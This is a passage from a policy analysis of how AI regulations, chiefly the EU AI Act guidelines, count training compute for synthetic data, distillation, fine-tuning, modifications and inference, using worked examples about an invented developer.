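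The exemption for public data is practical, since a developer that collects text from the internet can't tell which pages a model wrote. It also seems to let a developer lower its total by publishing its own synthetic data. That would help competitors, so few developers are likely to do it unless they are close to the threshold.

The European Commission changed the rule considerably while writing it. Its *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission Guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025), published that April, counted activities that were part of the training or fed directly into it, and left out everything before the main pre-training run. It had no exemption for public synthetic data or for training teacher and reward models. It allowed developers who bought synthetic data to make reasonable estimates if they did not know how many samples the seller had rejected. The final guidelines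 replaced this allowance with the general 30% margin of error.

They also don't address the computation used to *run* teacher and reward models, although they exempt the computation used to *train* them. Running a teacher clearly contributes to the new model's capabilities, so it should count under the general rule. A developer could argue otherwise, and the amount of computation can be large.

### A test based on the model's current state

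Erben and colleagues wanted a rule that would also work for training methods nobody has invented yet. They propose that, in doubtful cases, a computation counts if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates inputs that depend on the model's current state.

AlphaGo Zero's search counts under the second question, because the program's skill at the time determined which moves it found. The results would be much less useful for training a different program. Generating a set of synthetic textbooks doesn't count, because the developer could store them and train any number of models on them. Erben and colleagues compare this to preparing an ordinary data set, which nobody counts either. They acknowledge that excluding it conflicts with the recital, which explicitly names synthetic data generation.

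Their other argument for leaving it out is that it is hard to measure. A developer might keep one sample in ten or one in a hundred, so the same finished data set can have taken very different amounts of computation to produce, and only the company that generated it knows how much. The objection is strongest for purchased data, because a developer that generates its own can log the number of samples.

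The two questions can lead us to count some steps of a procedure but not others. For example, the Allen Institute for AI trained its language model Tülu 405B on pairs of better and worse answers. Other models can reuse the prompts, answers and ratings, so the computation used to produce them doesn't count towards Tülu 405B. The training also required the probability that an earlier version of the model would have given each answer. These probabilities are useless for other models, so calculating them counts towards Tülu 405B. This and the parameter updates took about 5 × 10^20 operations, less than a 50,000th of the computation used in the model's original training. Many disputes about which model a computation counts towards will involve amounts this small.

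To avoid such disputes, Erben and colleagues would let a developer leave minor techniques out of its detailed records if together they make up less than 20% of the total. The regulator could still ask about any of them. This saves a lot of paperwork for a model far from the threshold. The allowance is riskier near the threshold, since a developer that left out just under 20% could report 10^25 operations for a model that took almost 1.25 × 10^25.

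Distillation fits the test less well. In one common form, the teacher model gives the student model a probability for every possible next token. These probabilities are known as soft labels. Erben and colleagues count the computation for producing the labels, but not for training the teacher. But if the teacher labels a fixed collection of texts, the labels don't depend on the student's state, and the developer can store them for the next student. The computation for producing them should then be exempt, by the same reasoning the study applies to synthetic textbooks. An official would need to follow the study's list of examples here rather than its two questions.

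For some helper models, the test is stricter than the Commission's list of exemptions. If the helper and the main model train each other, Erben and colleagues count the training of both. This would apparently include a value function, which learns during reinforcement learning to predict how well the current model will score. The Commission exempts value functions.

### Models made from other models

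Developers can also combine trained models, most simply by averaging their parameters. Suppose a developer trains a base model with 8 × 10^24 operations, makes three specialised versions with another 10^24 each, and averages them. Adding up all the computation behind each version gives 2.7 × 10^25 operations, but this counts the base three times. Erben and colleagues count it once, which gives 1.1 × 10^25. The European Commission includes the computation behind the combined parameters and doesn't discuss shared bases, but counting the same operations three times would be hard to justify.

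The rules differ more over models with no common base. If a developer trains ten models separately, with 10^25 operations each, and combines their parameters, the Commission's rule gives 10^26 operations. Erben and colleagues get the same result if the developer averages the parameters. But if the developer turns the ten models into the experts of a mixture-of-experts model, Erben and colleagues count only the largest one, which gives 10^25. They reason that such a model mostly draws on abilities its parts already had. They admit that a developer could hide computation this way, by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones, and say they would reconsider if developers started doing it.

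*Measuring Training Compute*, by the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, uses joint training as its criterion. It counts separately trained models as one model, with all their computation, if the developer combines them and then trains the result further. A chatbot and a safety filter that have never been trained together remain two models, even if customers always use them together. Whether models were trained together is easier to check than whether combining them created new abilities, because joint training leaves records.

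### Discarded experiments

All three sets of rules exclude abandoned work, which is probably the largest exclusion in practice, given how little of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into final runs. The Frontier Model Forum argues that the final model doesn't explicitly contain information from discarded versions. The Joint Research Centre study likens what developers learn from those versions to what they learn from earlier research in the field.

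Excluding experiments is reasonable, because a count that included all of them would measure the size of the laboratory rather than the model. But developers could also call computation experimental to avoid explaining it. Suppose the invented developer had gone back to an earlier saved version of its model during the 90-day run and repeated ten days of training. The abandoned ten days would have taken about 5.5 × 10^24 operations, more than half the European threshold. To justify excluding them, the developer has to show that the final model descends from the earlier version and that it didn't train on anything the abandoned one produced. With saved versions and training logs, it is much easier to show the model's descent than to show what it didn't train on.

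### The invented developer's total

So far, the invented developer's declaration has covered only its final run of 4.9 × 10^25 operations. Suppose it also did the following:

- An in-house model with 200 billion parameters wrote 20 trillion tokens of synthetic text. The developer kept 2 trillion, which are among the 20.5 trillion training tokens, and didn't publish them.
- A teacher with a trillion parameters produced soft labels for 5 trillion of the training tokens. The developer had trained this teacher the year before on 10 trillion tokens.
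- Researchers spent 2.0 × 10^25 operations on experiments that they abandoned.

Running a model needs only the forward pass, so at two operations per parameter per token, the synthetic text took

2 × 200 × 10^9 × 20 × 10^12 = 8.0 × 10^24 FLOP

and the soft labels took

2 × 10^12 × 5 × 10^12 = 1.0 × 10^25 FLOP

Training the teacher took 6.0 × 10^25 operations, calculated with the short formula. The table is based on the assumption that running the teacher counts under the Commission's general rule.

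| Computation | Operations | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | Everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final training run | 4.9 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Generating synthetic text | 8.0 × 10^24 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Running the teacher | 1.0 × 10^25 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training the teacher | 6.0 × 10^25 | No | No | Yes |
| Abandoned experiments | 2.0 × 10^25 | No | No | Yes |
| **Total** | | **6.7 × 10^25** | **5.9 × 10^25** | **1.5 × 10^26** |

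The Frontier Model Forum's guidance doesn't mention synthetic data or teacher models. A developer that took this as permission to leave them out would report 4.9 × 10^25.

The two European totals differ by less than the 30% margin of error, so the choice between them hardly matters here. The full count is about three times the final run and would put the model above the American threshold of 10^26.

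Small changes to the example move the totals much further apart. If the developer had kept only one token in a hundred instead of one in ten, it would have generated 200 trillion tokens, using 8.0 × 10^25 operations. The Commission's total would rise to 1.4 × 10^26, while the total under the study's rule would stay at 5.9 × 10^25. The 20% allowance could lower the study's total to 4.9 × 10^25, because running the teacher makes up only 17% of it.

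The count depends even more on how the developer uses the teacher. If the developer had started the new model from the teacher's parameters instead of training it on the teacher's labels, the Commission's rule would have added the 6.0 × 10^25 operations used to train the teacher. The rule adds none of them for distillation, although the new model benefits from the teacher's training in both cases.

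For a smaller model, whether the extra duties apply can depend on which computation is attributed to it. Suppose the developer also trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens, including the 5 trillion that the teacher has already labelled. The training takes 6.3 × 10^24 operations, which is below the European threshold, but adding the computation used to produce the soft labels brings the total to 1.6 × 10^25, which is above it. The Commission should state whether running a teacher counts.

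The labels now belong to two models, and neither rule specifies how to divide them. If each model's total includes the full 1.0 × 10^25 operations, adding the totals counts those operations twice. An official has to remove such duplicates before comparing the sum of declared totals with the fleet's capacity.

### Capability that the count misses

In 2025, writers from Google DeepMind and Epoch AI argued that compute rules were covering less of what makes models capable. When lawmakers drafted the AI Act, pre-training accounted for 90% to 99% of a model's training compute. Developers have since come to rely much more on distillation, synthetic data and reward models, which rules often leave out.

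Distillation is their clearest example. DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97% of its teacher's performance with 3% of the compute used to train the teacher. Meta later used a larger model, Behemoth, to train smaller models in its Llama 4 family. OpenAI researchers partly credited reward models for a gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

For synthetic data, the writers cite what they call an extreme case, Microsoft's phi-4, which learned partly from text that GPT-4o had written. Generating this text took about 25% as much computation as phi-4's pre-training. The European rule would count this computation if the text isn't public, so the objection applies more to Executive Order 14110, which didn't include synthetic data. Even the European rule may not cover newer methods. The developers of Kimi K2, a Chinese model, had models create whole practice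 environments, with tasks, tools and grading criteria, and it isn't clear how much of that work counts as "data".

Adding up all the computation wouldn't solve the problem either, because some operations improve a model much more than others. OpenAI's o1 scored 77% on a test of difficult science questions, compared with 48% for GPT-4o. The writers believe that o1 was based on GPT-4o and that its extra training took less than 10% of GPT-4o's pre-training compute, though OpenAI hasn't published the figures. They add that o1 used more computation on each answer, which training compute doesn't include.

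One reply is that a threshold is only a filter. The writers accept this but warn that the count could become a poor guide even to which models are at the frontier. A developer near the threshold can shift work into whatever the rule exempts, so the errors won't be random.

The other reply is that regulators don't have to rely on the threshold. The Commission can designate a model as posing systemic risk even if its training took less than 10^25 operations, based on criteria such as its capabilities and reach. Erben and colleagues give this answer to critics who point out that small models keep improving. This power is a good safeguard against a capable distilled model that is already well known, but it works less well as a routine check, because the Commission has to find the model and justify the designation itself, whereas a developer above the threshold has to notify the Commission.

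Counting the teacher's training in full would cover more distilled models, but it would cover far too many. A model with a billion parameters, small enough to run on a phone, would be assigned the hypothetical teacher's 6.0 × 10^25 operations and count as a systemic risk. There is also no good way to assign it a smaller share. Erben and colleagues point out that nobody can reliably measure how much of a model's ability comes from the models that helped train it, let alone convert that into operations.

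New York lawmakers tried another approach in the version of the RAISE Act that they passed in June 2025. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost above $100 million, and any model distilled from one of these if the distilled model's own compute cost more than $5 million. Because the clause depends on which model another was distilled from, nobody has to divide up the teacher's operations, and the cost limit excludes phone-sized models. At $7 million per 10^25 operations, a rough price that Erben and colleagues cite, $5 million pays for about 7 × 10^24 operations. The clause wouldn't have applied to the invented developer's models, because their teacher took less than 10^26. New York has since amended the act, so developers should check whether the clause is still in the version that takes effect in January 2027.

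## Counting fine-tuning and other changes to an existing model

A company that modifies an existing model starts from computation that someone else paid for, so it may need few chips of its own, even if the resulting model is among the largest in the world.

Suppose the invented developer publishes its model's parameters, and a software company with 100 H100s downloads them. The company trains the model on 43 billion tokens of engineering documents for 30 days at 40% utilisation. This takes about 1.0 × 10^23 operations, or 0.2% of the original 4.9 × 10^25. An official would calculate from the company's purchase records that its chips can't exceed 6.2 × 10^24 operations in a year, even at their 8-bit peak. The official would rightly conclude that the company hasn't trained a model above the European threshold by itself, but the total computation used to train the model it now has is almost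 five times that threshold.

Chip records don't show whether a model was built from an existing one, so the official needs other evidence. The company may name the original model in its documentation. If both models' parameters are available, the official can also compare them. A short fine-tuning run usually leaves parameters close to their starting values, while models trained separately have unrelated parameters.

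### Further training by the original developer

The European Commission treats a modification differently depending on who makes it. Under its guidelines, a model's life begins with its large pre-training run, and all later development by the same developer, or on its behalf, counts as part of the same model, whether it happens before or after release.

If the invented developer spends another 6.0 × 10^24 operations on fine-tuning the following year, the model's total rises to 5.5 × 10^25. This makes little difference, because the model was already far above the threshold. But if a model had taken 9.6 × 10^24 operations, another 5 × 10^23 would bring it to 1.01 × 10^25, and its developer would have to notify the Commission even though the extra training was only about 5% of the original. The Commission expects developers to monitor the total for the model's whole life, though a developer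 might object that the AI Act's recital mentions only activities before deployment.

For now, the European Commission treats all versions from the same developer and the same pre-training run as one model, even if they have different names. In its answers to companies' questions, it explains that developers constantly make small changes to released models and sometimes sell a heavily retrained version under a new name, and that it couldn't find a good boundary between relevant and irrelevant changes. Erben and colleagues describe the same difficulty, citing OpenAI's frequent updates. According to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the final guidelines with the consultation draft, the final text made it explicit that a developer's own further training never creates a new model.

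This is the cautious choice for counting, because the total can only go up, but it is more lenient about deadlines. The Commission accepts that the extra time for older models, until August 2027, may also cover a version released today if it descends from one of them. Outsiders often can't check whether it does, because developers don't always disclose which pre-training run a release came from.

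### The one-third rule

The AI Act doesn't specify when a company that modifies another company's model becomes responsible for the result. The European Commission considers the modifying company the provider, the Act's term for the company with the legal duties, only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats a modification that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indicator of such a change.

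For the invented model, the one-third limit is 1.6 × 10^25 operations. By the short formula, another company would have to train the model on about 6.8 trillion more tokens to reach it. The software company with 100 chips used about 1/160 of the limit.

The Commission made the limit relative because training on the same data takes more operations if the model has more parameters. A model with 40 billion parameters, trained on the same 20.5 trillion tokens, would have taken 4.9 × 10^24 operations. A third of that is a tenth of the limit for the invented model, but it also corresponds to about 6.8 trillion tokens. A fixed limit would have let companies make much larger changes to small models than to big ones. But the rule doesn't correct for the amount of data in the original training. If two models have the same number of parameters and one was trained on twice as many tokens, another company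 can also use twice as many tokens to modify that one before reaching the limit.

Any error in the estimate of the original model's compute also carries over to the limit. With the 30% margin for declarations, a third of the invented model's true total could be anywhere from 1.1 × 10^25 to 2.1 × 10^25. A broader definition of training compute also raises the limit, so others can use more compute to modify the model before reaching it. Including the private synthetic data and the teacher's labels from the earlier example brought the developer's total to 6.7 × 10^25, a third of which is 2.2 × 10^25.

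The Commission expects a modification of this size to change the model noticeably and to create risks that the original developer couldn't have foreseen. It doesn't explain why it set the fraction at a third. It admits that few modifications may reach the limit now and describes the rule as mainly forward-looking.

A company that crosses the limit has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them. But if the original model counts as a systemic risk, the modified model does too, and the company takes on all the extra duties for such models.

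When an unrelated company fine-tunes a model with fewer operations than the limit, those operations don't count towards any company's total, though they would if the original developer had done the same work. This can leave a model above the European threshold without anyone having to report it. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations and another adds 2 × 10^24. The combined 1.1 × 10^25 exceeds the threshold, but the original developer's total is below it and the modification is less than a third of the original. The gap is small, since the combined total can't exceed about 1.33 × 10^25 after one such modification, but two cooperating companies could easily use it.

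The companies would have to be truly independent of each other. The Commission decides case by case who carried out a modification, and it may consider the contracts between the companies and who controls the model's parameters. This matters especially when customers fine-tune a model through an online service without receiving the parameters. The service's owner performs the operations on its own chips and keeps control of the result, so there is a good argument for adding those operations to the owner's total.

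### When the original figure is unknown

To apply the one-third rule, a company needs to know how much computation went into the original model. If it can't be expected to know this and can't estimate it, the Commission replaces the missing figure with a threshold from its rules. For a model with systemic risk, the limit becomes a third of 10^25, or 3.3 × 10^24. For other general-purpose models, it becomes a third of 10^23, or 3.3 × 10^22.

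The table shows how long 1,000 H100s would need to reach each limit at 40% utilisation. The second model is also invented, and took 9 × 10^24 operations.

| Original model | Is its total known? | Limit | Time on 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| The invented model, with systemic risk | Yes | 1.6 × 10^25 | 480 days |
| The invented model, with systemic risk | No | 3.3 × 10^24 | 98 days |
| A smaller model without systemic risk | Yes | 3.0 × 10^24 | 88 days |
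| A smaller model without systemic risk | No | 3.3 × 10^22 | 1 day |

If the total is unknown, the limit falls to about a fifth of what it would otherwise be for the invented model, and to a ninetieth for the smaller model. A company with one server of eight H100s could reach the lowest limit in about four months.

The fallback is strict because companies would avoid finding out how much compute the original model took if not knowing gave them a higher limit. It assumes the smallest total that would put a model above the relevant threshold, so a company usually gains by getting the real figure. An exception is a model that the Commission has designated as a systemic risk although it took less than 10^25 operations to train. If such a model took 5 × 10^24 operations, a company that knows this has a limit of a third of that, or 1.7 × 10^24, while a company that doesn't know has a limit of 3.3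 × 10^24.

Companies that are harmed by not knowing a model's training compute often can't obtain the figure. The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists computational resources among the contents of the technical file that developers keep for the authorities. Its list for the separate file that goes to companies building on the model includes the architecture, the parameters and information about the training data, but not computational resources. A developer that doesn't want competitors to modify its model heavily could therefore keep its compute total secret to make doing so more burdensome.

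Companies can deal with part of the problem by contract. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) covers contract terms for dividing responsibility between developers and their licensees, and such a contract could also require the developer to disclose its total training compute. That doesn't help a company that downloads a model without negotiating a contract. A better remedy would be for the Commission to publish the totals it receives in notifications, or at least give them to companies that ask, since one number with two significant figures reveals little about a developer's methods.

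A company can also estimate the total itself. If it knows that the invented model is dense and has 400 billion parameters, and estimates that the developer used between 10 and 30 trillion tokens, the short formula gives between 2.4 × 10^25 and 7.2 × 10^25 operations. The limit is then between 8.0 × 10^24 and 2.4 × 10^25. Even the lower limit is more than twice the fallback, so the company has a reason to offer almost any estimate rather than admit that it can't make one, and to choose the top of the range. An official should ask for the assumptions behind the estimate and use the bottom of the range unless the company can support a higher figure.

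### Several modifications in a row

Several developers often modify the same open model in turn. For example, one company adds a language, a second trains the result to write software, and a third adapts that version for banks. The Commission's guidelines don't explain how to apply the one-third rule to a chain of changes like this.

Suppose three unrelated companies modify the hypothetical model one after another, each using 1.5 × 10^25 operations. The first company stays just below the limit of 1.6 × 10^25. Whether the second exceeds it depends on how an official interprets the rule.

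| What the official compares | Second company's count | Limit | Is it the provider? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own work with the invented developer's training | 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^25 | No |
| Its own work with everything behind the version it received | 1.5 × 10^25 | 2.1 × 10^25 | No |
| All modifications so far with the invented developer's training | 3.0 × 10^25 | 1.6 × 10^25 | Yes |

The guidelines fit the first two readings better, because they refer to the computation used for "the modification". But under both readings, the third company isn't the provider either. Nobody is then responsible for the changes, even though the three companies together added 4.5 × 10^25 operations, almost as much as the original training. The second reading is the most permissive, because the limit rises with each modification. Three companies that each added just under a third of the computation behind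 the model they received could bring the total to 1.16 × 10^26 operations, more than twice the original.

The third reading prevents this, but it makes the second company responsible because of work the first company did. It also requires each company to pass on a record of the operations it used, and a company that receives a model without this record would have to estimate the number. Still, this seems the best reading. The rule exists because the original developer can't foresee what a heavily changed model will do, and the difficulty of foreseeing this depends on how much the model has changed, regardless of how many companies changed it. At the very least, an official should add up successive modifications by the same company. Otherwise, the company could avoid the limit by splitting one long run into two.

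### California's running total

California's SB 53 adds the compute used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications to that of the original training run, and applies its threshold of 10^26 operations to the total.

For the chain of three companies, this gives 9.4 × 10^25 operations, just below the threshold. A fourth modification of the same size would bring the total to 1.09 × 10^26. The official doesn't have to choose between three readings, because the order and size of the steps don't affect the sum. Small steps are also counted, whereas the European rule leaves them out. But the official still needs figures from every company in the chain and has to decide which other changes are "material".

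A running total has a disadvantage when the original model is already above the threshold. If the original took 1.2 × 10^26 operations, every fine-tuned version is also above 10^26, including one that a student made in an afternoon. The total is a good measure of the model's size but a poor guide to who should be responsible for it, so a law that counts this way needs a separate rule for deciding which companies or people have duties. The European rule has the opposite weakness, since it focuses on who is responsible and does not add up the total.

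### Large changes from small additions

Both methods are based on the assumption that a modification using few operations changes a model little. Reasoning models are evidence against this. In reasoning training, developers use reinforcement learning and other methods to teach a model to work through a problem in many steps before answering.

OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, is the best-known early case. It scored 77% on difficult science questions, up from GPT-4o's 48%, and this gain probably took less than 10% more training compute. Epoch AI also reports that the score on the hardest level of a mathematics test rose from 50% to 95%. Using the same compute for more pre-training would have made almost no difference.

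The evidence from the Chinese company DeepSeek is cleaner, because the scores come from the same model at different stages of one training run. DeepSeek R1-Zero scored 10% on a 2024 mathematics competition at the start of reinforcement learning and 71% after 8,000 training steps. The reinforcement learning took about a fifth as much computation as pre-training the base model.

These developers modified their own models, so the one-third rule wouldn't have applied to them, but an unrelated company could do the same to a model it had downloaded. For the invented model, 10% of the original training is 4.9 × 10^24 operations and 20% is 9.8 × 10^24. Both figures are below the limit of 1.6 × 10^25 that applies if the company knows the original total, but above the fallback limit of 3.3 × 10^24. Two companies could therefore make identical changes to the same model, and only the one that couldn't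 find out or estimate the original figure would be presumed responsible.

The figures for o1 are uncertain, and the gains were largest in mathematics and science, where a computer can check many answers automatically, so they don't show that every ability improves as much. Lowering the limit to 5% would cover both cases but would still miss the school mathematics experiment described earlier, in which the extra training took only about 2% of the original compute.

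Reinforcement learning may now take a much larger share of training compute than it did for these models. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that compute for reasoning training was growing tenfold every three to five months, while pre-training compute grew four- to fivefold a year. It expected that reasoning training could soon make up most of the total. No developer could have afforded that growth for long. Reasoning training that started at 10% of pre-training compute would have reached at least 25 times the original pre-training compute within a year.

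The current share of compute used for reinforcement learning is hard to establish because developers publish little about it. Erben and colleagues noted in 2025 that DeepSeek was the only maker of reasoning models to have shared detailed information about its methods or its division of compute. An official shouldn't assume that the shares of 10% and 20% still hold, and should ask developers to report reinforcement learning separately. If original developers now use as much compute for it as for pre-training, a company that copies their methods on somebody else's model could cross the one-third limit.

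### Judging a modified model by its behaviour

If small additions can have large effects, a regulator could measure the effects instead. *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models* (Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues, 2025), a companion to the study by Erben and colleagues, proposes measuring how much a model's behaviour has changed as one part of deciding whether it is a new model. An official can measure this change directly, by testing the model before and after the modification, or indirectly, from facts about the modification such as the amount of computation and data. The one-third rule is an indirect measure.

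Under the direct approach, the official can compare either the models' capability profiles, meaning their results in different areas, or their answers to each question. Comparing answers can reveal changes that comparing profiles misses. Suppose the original and the modified model each answer 700 of 1,000 questions correctly but fail on completely different questions. Their scores are identical, but on 600 questions one model is right and the other wrong, and a company that relied on the original would find the new version very different.

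A language model can give different answers to the same question, so the official first has to measure how much the original model's answers vary. Only differences beyond that baseline are evidence of a change. The official also needs access to the original model for this comparison, and its developer may have withdrawn or replaced it.

The choice of questions matters even more. Fine-tuning can make a model comply with dangerous requests it used to refuse, without changing its score in mathematics or science, so a test of those subjects would not detect the increased risk. Conversely, training a model to answer in a different style could change thousands of answers without making it more dangerous. A behavioural test therefore has to focus on the abilities and safeguards the regulator worries about, and somebody has to decide how large a difference is significant.

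The AI Act already has a test for changes to AI systems, which are finished products built around a model, that doesn't use a compute threshold. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by the Brussels research centre CERRE, gives the example of a company that uses a general-purpose chat system to build a tool for ranking job applicants. The new purpose makes the company the provider of a high-risk system, even if it changes no parameters. For systems that are already high-risk, officials compare the changed version with the one that passed an official assessment. CERRE points out that general-purpose systems usually have no such assessment to compare against. A behavioural test for modified models would face the same difficulty unless the original developer had kept detailed test results.

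Testing is also expensive, and a small company might spend more on thorough testing than on the fine-tuning itself. Compute can therefore serve as a filter for modifications too, with the modified model's behaviour used to determine which ones matter.

The Commission's guidelines leave room for this, because they define a significant change by its effects and call the one-third figure only indicative. Technology's Legal Edge, a legal blog, interprets them as requiring a case-by-case assessment. The Commission's *General FAQ* is less clear. It says companies become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they use more than a third of the original compute. If a company used 10% and transformed the model's abilities, it could cite the FAQ to argue that it isn't a provider, while an official could cite the guidelines to argue that it is. The Commission should correct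 the FAQ and name a few kinds of change, such as removing safeguards, that call for testing regardless of how much compute they use.

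## Counting inference and the software around a model

A company can make a model more capable without changing its parameters, by using more computation for each answer or by giving the model better software to work with. Neither method falls under the rules on modifications or adds training compute to anyone's total.

### How a model gains ability after training

The simplest method is longer reasoning. A language model writes one token at a time and does a similar amount of computation for each, so it can use more computation on a hard problem by working through intermediate steps before answering. Each step can also build on the last. Reasoning training teaches a model to do this well, but the user or the service often decides how long it reasons.

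Software can also run a model many times on the same problem and then select an answer, for example by taking the most common one, testing each attempted program, or using a second model to rate the attempts. This helps most when checking an answer is easier than finding it.

Scaffolding is the software around a model, such as tools, memory and control loops. With a search tool, the model writes a query, and the software runs the search and adds the results to the model's input. Memory stores notes that would otherwise be lost from a long conversation. A control loop prompts the model for its next step, carries it out, adds the result to the model's input and repeats. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) describes an early example called AutoGPT. It had OpenAI's GPT-4 break a goal into smaller tasks, put them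 in order, store the list and work through it.

### What inference costs

Inference takes about two operations per active parameter per token:

C ≈ 2 × P × T

Here P is the number of active parameters and T the number of tokens processed. With the invented model's 400 billion parameters, each token takes about 8 × 10^11 operations. Suppose the model processes 200 billion tokens a day for customers after its release:

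8 × 10^11 × 200 × 10^9 × 365 ≈ 5.8 × 10^25 FLOP a year

This is about a fifth more than the training run. Training takes six operations per parameter per token, so a dense model's inference compute overtakes its training compute once the model has processed three times as many tokens as it was trained on. For the invented model, that takes about 308 days.

Cloud services already count tokens to bill customers. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon all meter the tokens in each request. They also identify which tokens a model uses for reasoning and which have earlier calculations that the service has saved and can reuse. An official should count tokens with reused calculations separately, because they need much less new computation.

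To convert tokens into operations, the official also needs the number of active parameters, which developers often keep confidential. If the invented model were a mixture-of-experts model with 40 billion active parameters, the same 200 billion tokens a day would take only 5.8 × 10^24 operations a year.

The ratio of training to inference compute varies too much for an official to estimate one from the other. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) cites a report that inference uses about four times as much compute as training. OpenAI, however, used about as much compute for inference as for research in 2025.

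### Where the rules draw the line

Ansari compared the EU AI Act, Executive Order 14110 and the UK's emerging code of practice, and found that none bases duties on how much inference a model does for users. The European rule does count some inference during development, such as generating private synthetic data or attempts for reinforcement learning.

Whether operations count towards a model's total therefore depends on how their output is used. Suppose the invented model makes 1,000 attempts at a mathematics problem, each 1,000 tokens long, which takes 8 × 10^17 operations. These operations count if the developer uses the attempts for reinforcement learning, but not if a customer asks for the attempts and keeps the best one.

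Conversations with customers are harder to classify if the developer later trains on them. An official could argue that the model's responses count as private synthetic data. The developer could reply that it generated the responses to serve customers and would have done so anyway. The test proposed by Erben and colleagues would probably exclude these conversations, because the developer could store them and use them to train any model.

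Erben and colleagues exclude inference for users because it happens after the developer has finished the model, and the threshold is aimed at developers. This is a good reason when a developer publishes the model's parameters and others run it, but a weaker one when the developer runs the service itself, chooses how long the model reasons and builds the scaffolding. Erben and colleagues accept that combining training and inference compute in one threshold could be useful in some contexts.

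A better reason not to add a year's inference to the training total is that the sum would largely measure popularity. A model that answers a billion easy questions can use more computation than one that spends a month on a single hard problem. The extra ability comes from the computation spent on each task, which an annual total doesn't show.

But a count that leaves out inference misses much of what a finished product can do. A paper by researchers at Google DeepMind and Epoch AI gives the example of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, which gives a Claude model access to external tools and databases. This scaffolding makes the model much better at programming without adding to its training compute.

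### Early estimates of the gains

AlphaGo Zero, the Go program whose training included so much search, also played better with search after training. According to *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025), the same training compute produced a program rated about 5,185 with search and 3,055 without it on the Elo scale, which ranks players by their results against one another. The lower rating is around the level of a professional, and the best human players were in the low 3,000s.

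For language models, Davidson and colleagues tried to express such gains as equivalent training compute. They estimated how much training compute a model without the improvement would need to match the improved model's score, then divided that by the original training compute. They call the result the compute-equivalent gain. A gain of 5 means that the improvement raised the score on that test as much as using five times the training compute would have.

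| Method | Test | Equivalent gain in training compute | Inference per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools such as a calculator and a search engine | Facts, mathematics and dates | More than 20 times | Unchanged |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Some reasoning tests | About 9 times or more | 10 times |
| Choosing the best of 100 solutions | Mathematics | More than 26 times | 200 times |
| An agent that searches through possible actions | Programming | More than 10 times | About 80 times |

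The first row comes from Toolformer, a small model that outperformed GPT-3 on these tests even though GPT-3 used about 20 times as much training compute. Toolformer's developers had to fine-tune it to use the tools, but this took only about 0.1% of its original training compute. Access to a translation system didn't noticeably improve its translations.

A fivefold gain would let the invented model match, on one test, a model trained with about 2.5 × 10^26 operations, which is above the American thresholds. The invented model's official total would still be 4.9 × 10^25.

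These figures are rough and now mainly of historical interest. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments and relied on published results, which often gave only a minimum. When they checked step-by-step reasoning on newer models, the gains were smaller. For some agents, they couldn't calculate a gain because the model couldn't do the task without scaffolding.

### GPT-6 Astra with two kinds of scaffolding

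More recent evidence comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games without instructions. The model has to explore each game, work out its rules and goal, and win. The test measures whether the model succeeds and how efficiently it does so compared with people.

ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, tested Astra with two harnesses, its term for the software that connects a model to the games. The Standard harness, which is the same for all developers' models, let Astra carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter harness used OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. The table gives scores and rounded costs for four of the six levels of reasoning effort.

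| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |

The best score rose from 62.7% to 99.9% with the same model. Scaffolding mattered more than reasoning effort here, since Astra scored higher with OpenAI's features and no extra reasoning than with maximum reasoning in the Standard harness.

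The better results also took less inference. Across the 167 combinations of game and reasoning effort that Astra solved in both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with OpenAI's features. An official who judged the two setups by token count would have rated the weaker one as more capable. Counting inference is therefore a poor way to correct for scaffolding, even if it helps to correct for longer reasoning.

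ARC Prize tested only one model, Astra, in this comparison. The games had fixed rules and clear goals, and ARC Prize cautions that they don't represent the complexity of the real world. Remembering earlier events probably matters more in these games than in many other tasks. But OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar improvement with the same two features in the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI ran that test itself, but ARC Prize's later result makes OpenAI's finding more credible.

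Comparisons between models can be badly misleading if they mix harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports, including TNW's own earlier coverage, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's had not. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a large improvement over Sol.

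Models can also write some of their own scaffolding. In a third harness, ARC Prize let Astra run code, and the model built tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote a program to find paths, then others to handle combat and predict where patrols would move. A developer therefore can't give a regulator a complete list of the tools its model will use.

### How far inference can replace training

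Ord cites research suggesting that a tenfold increase in inference on a task can improve performance as much as a three- to tenfold increase in pre-training. In his example, a model trained with 10^24 operations uses 10,000 times as much inference to perform like one trained with 10^27, or 1,000 times as much pre-training. This is consistent with the research, since four tenfold increases in inference would be worth between 81 and 10,000 times as much pre-training.

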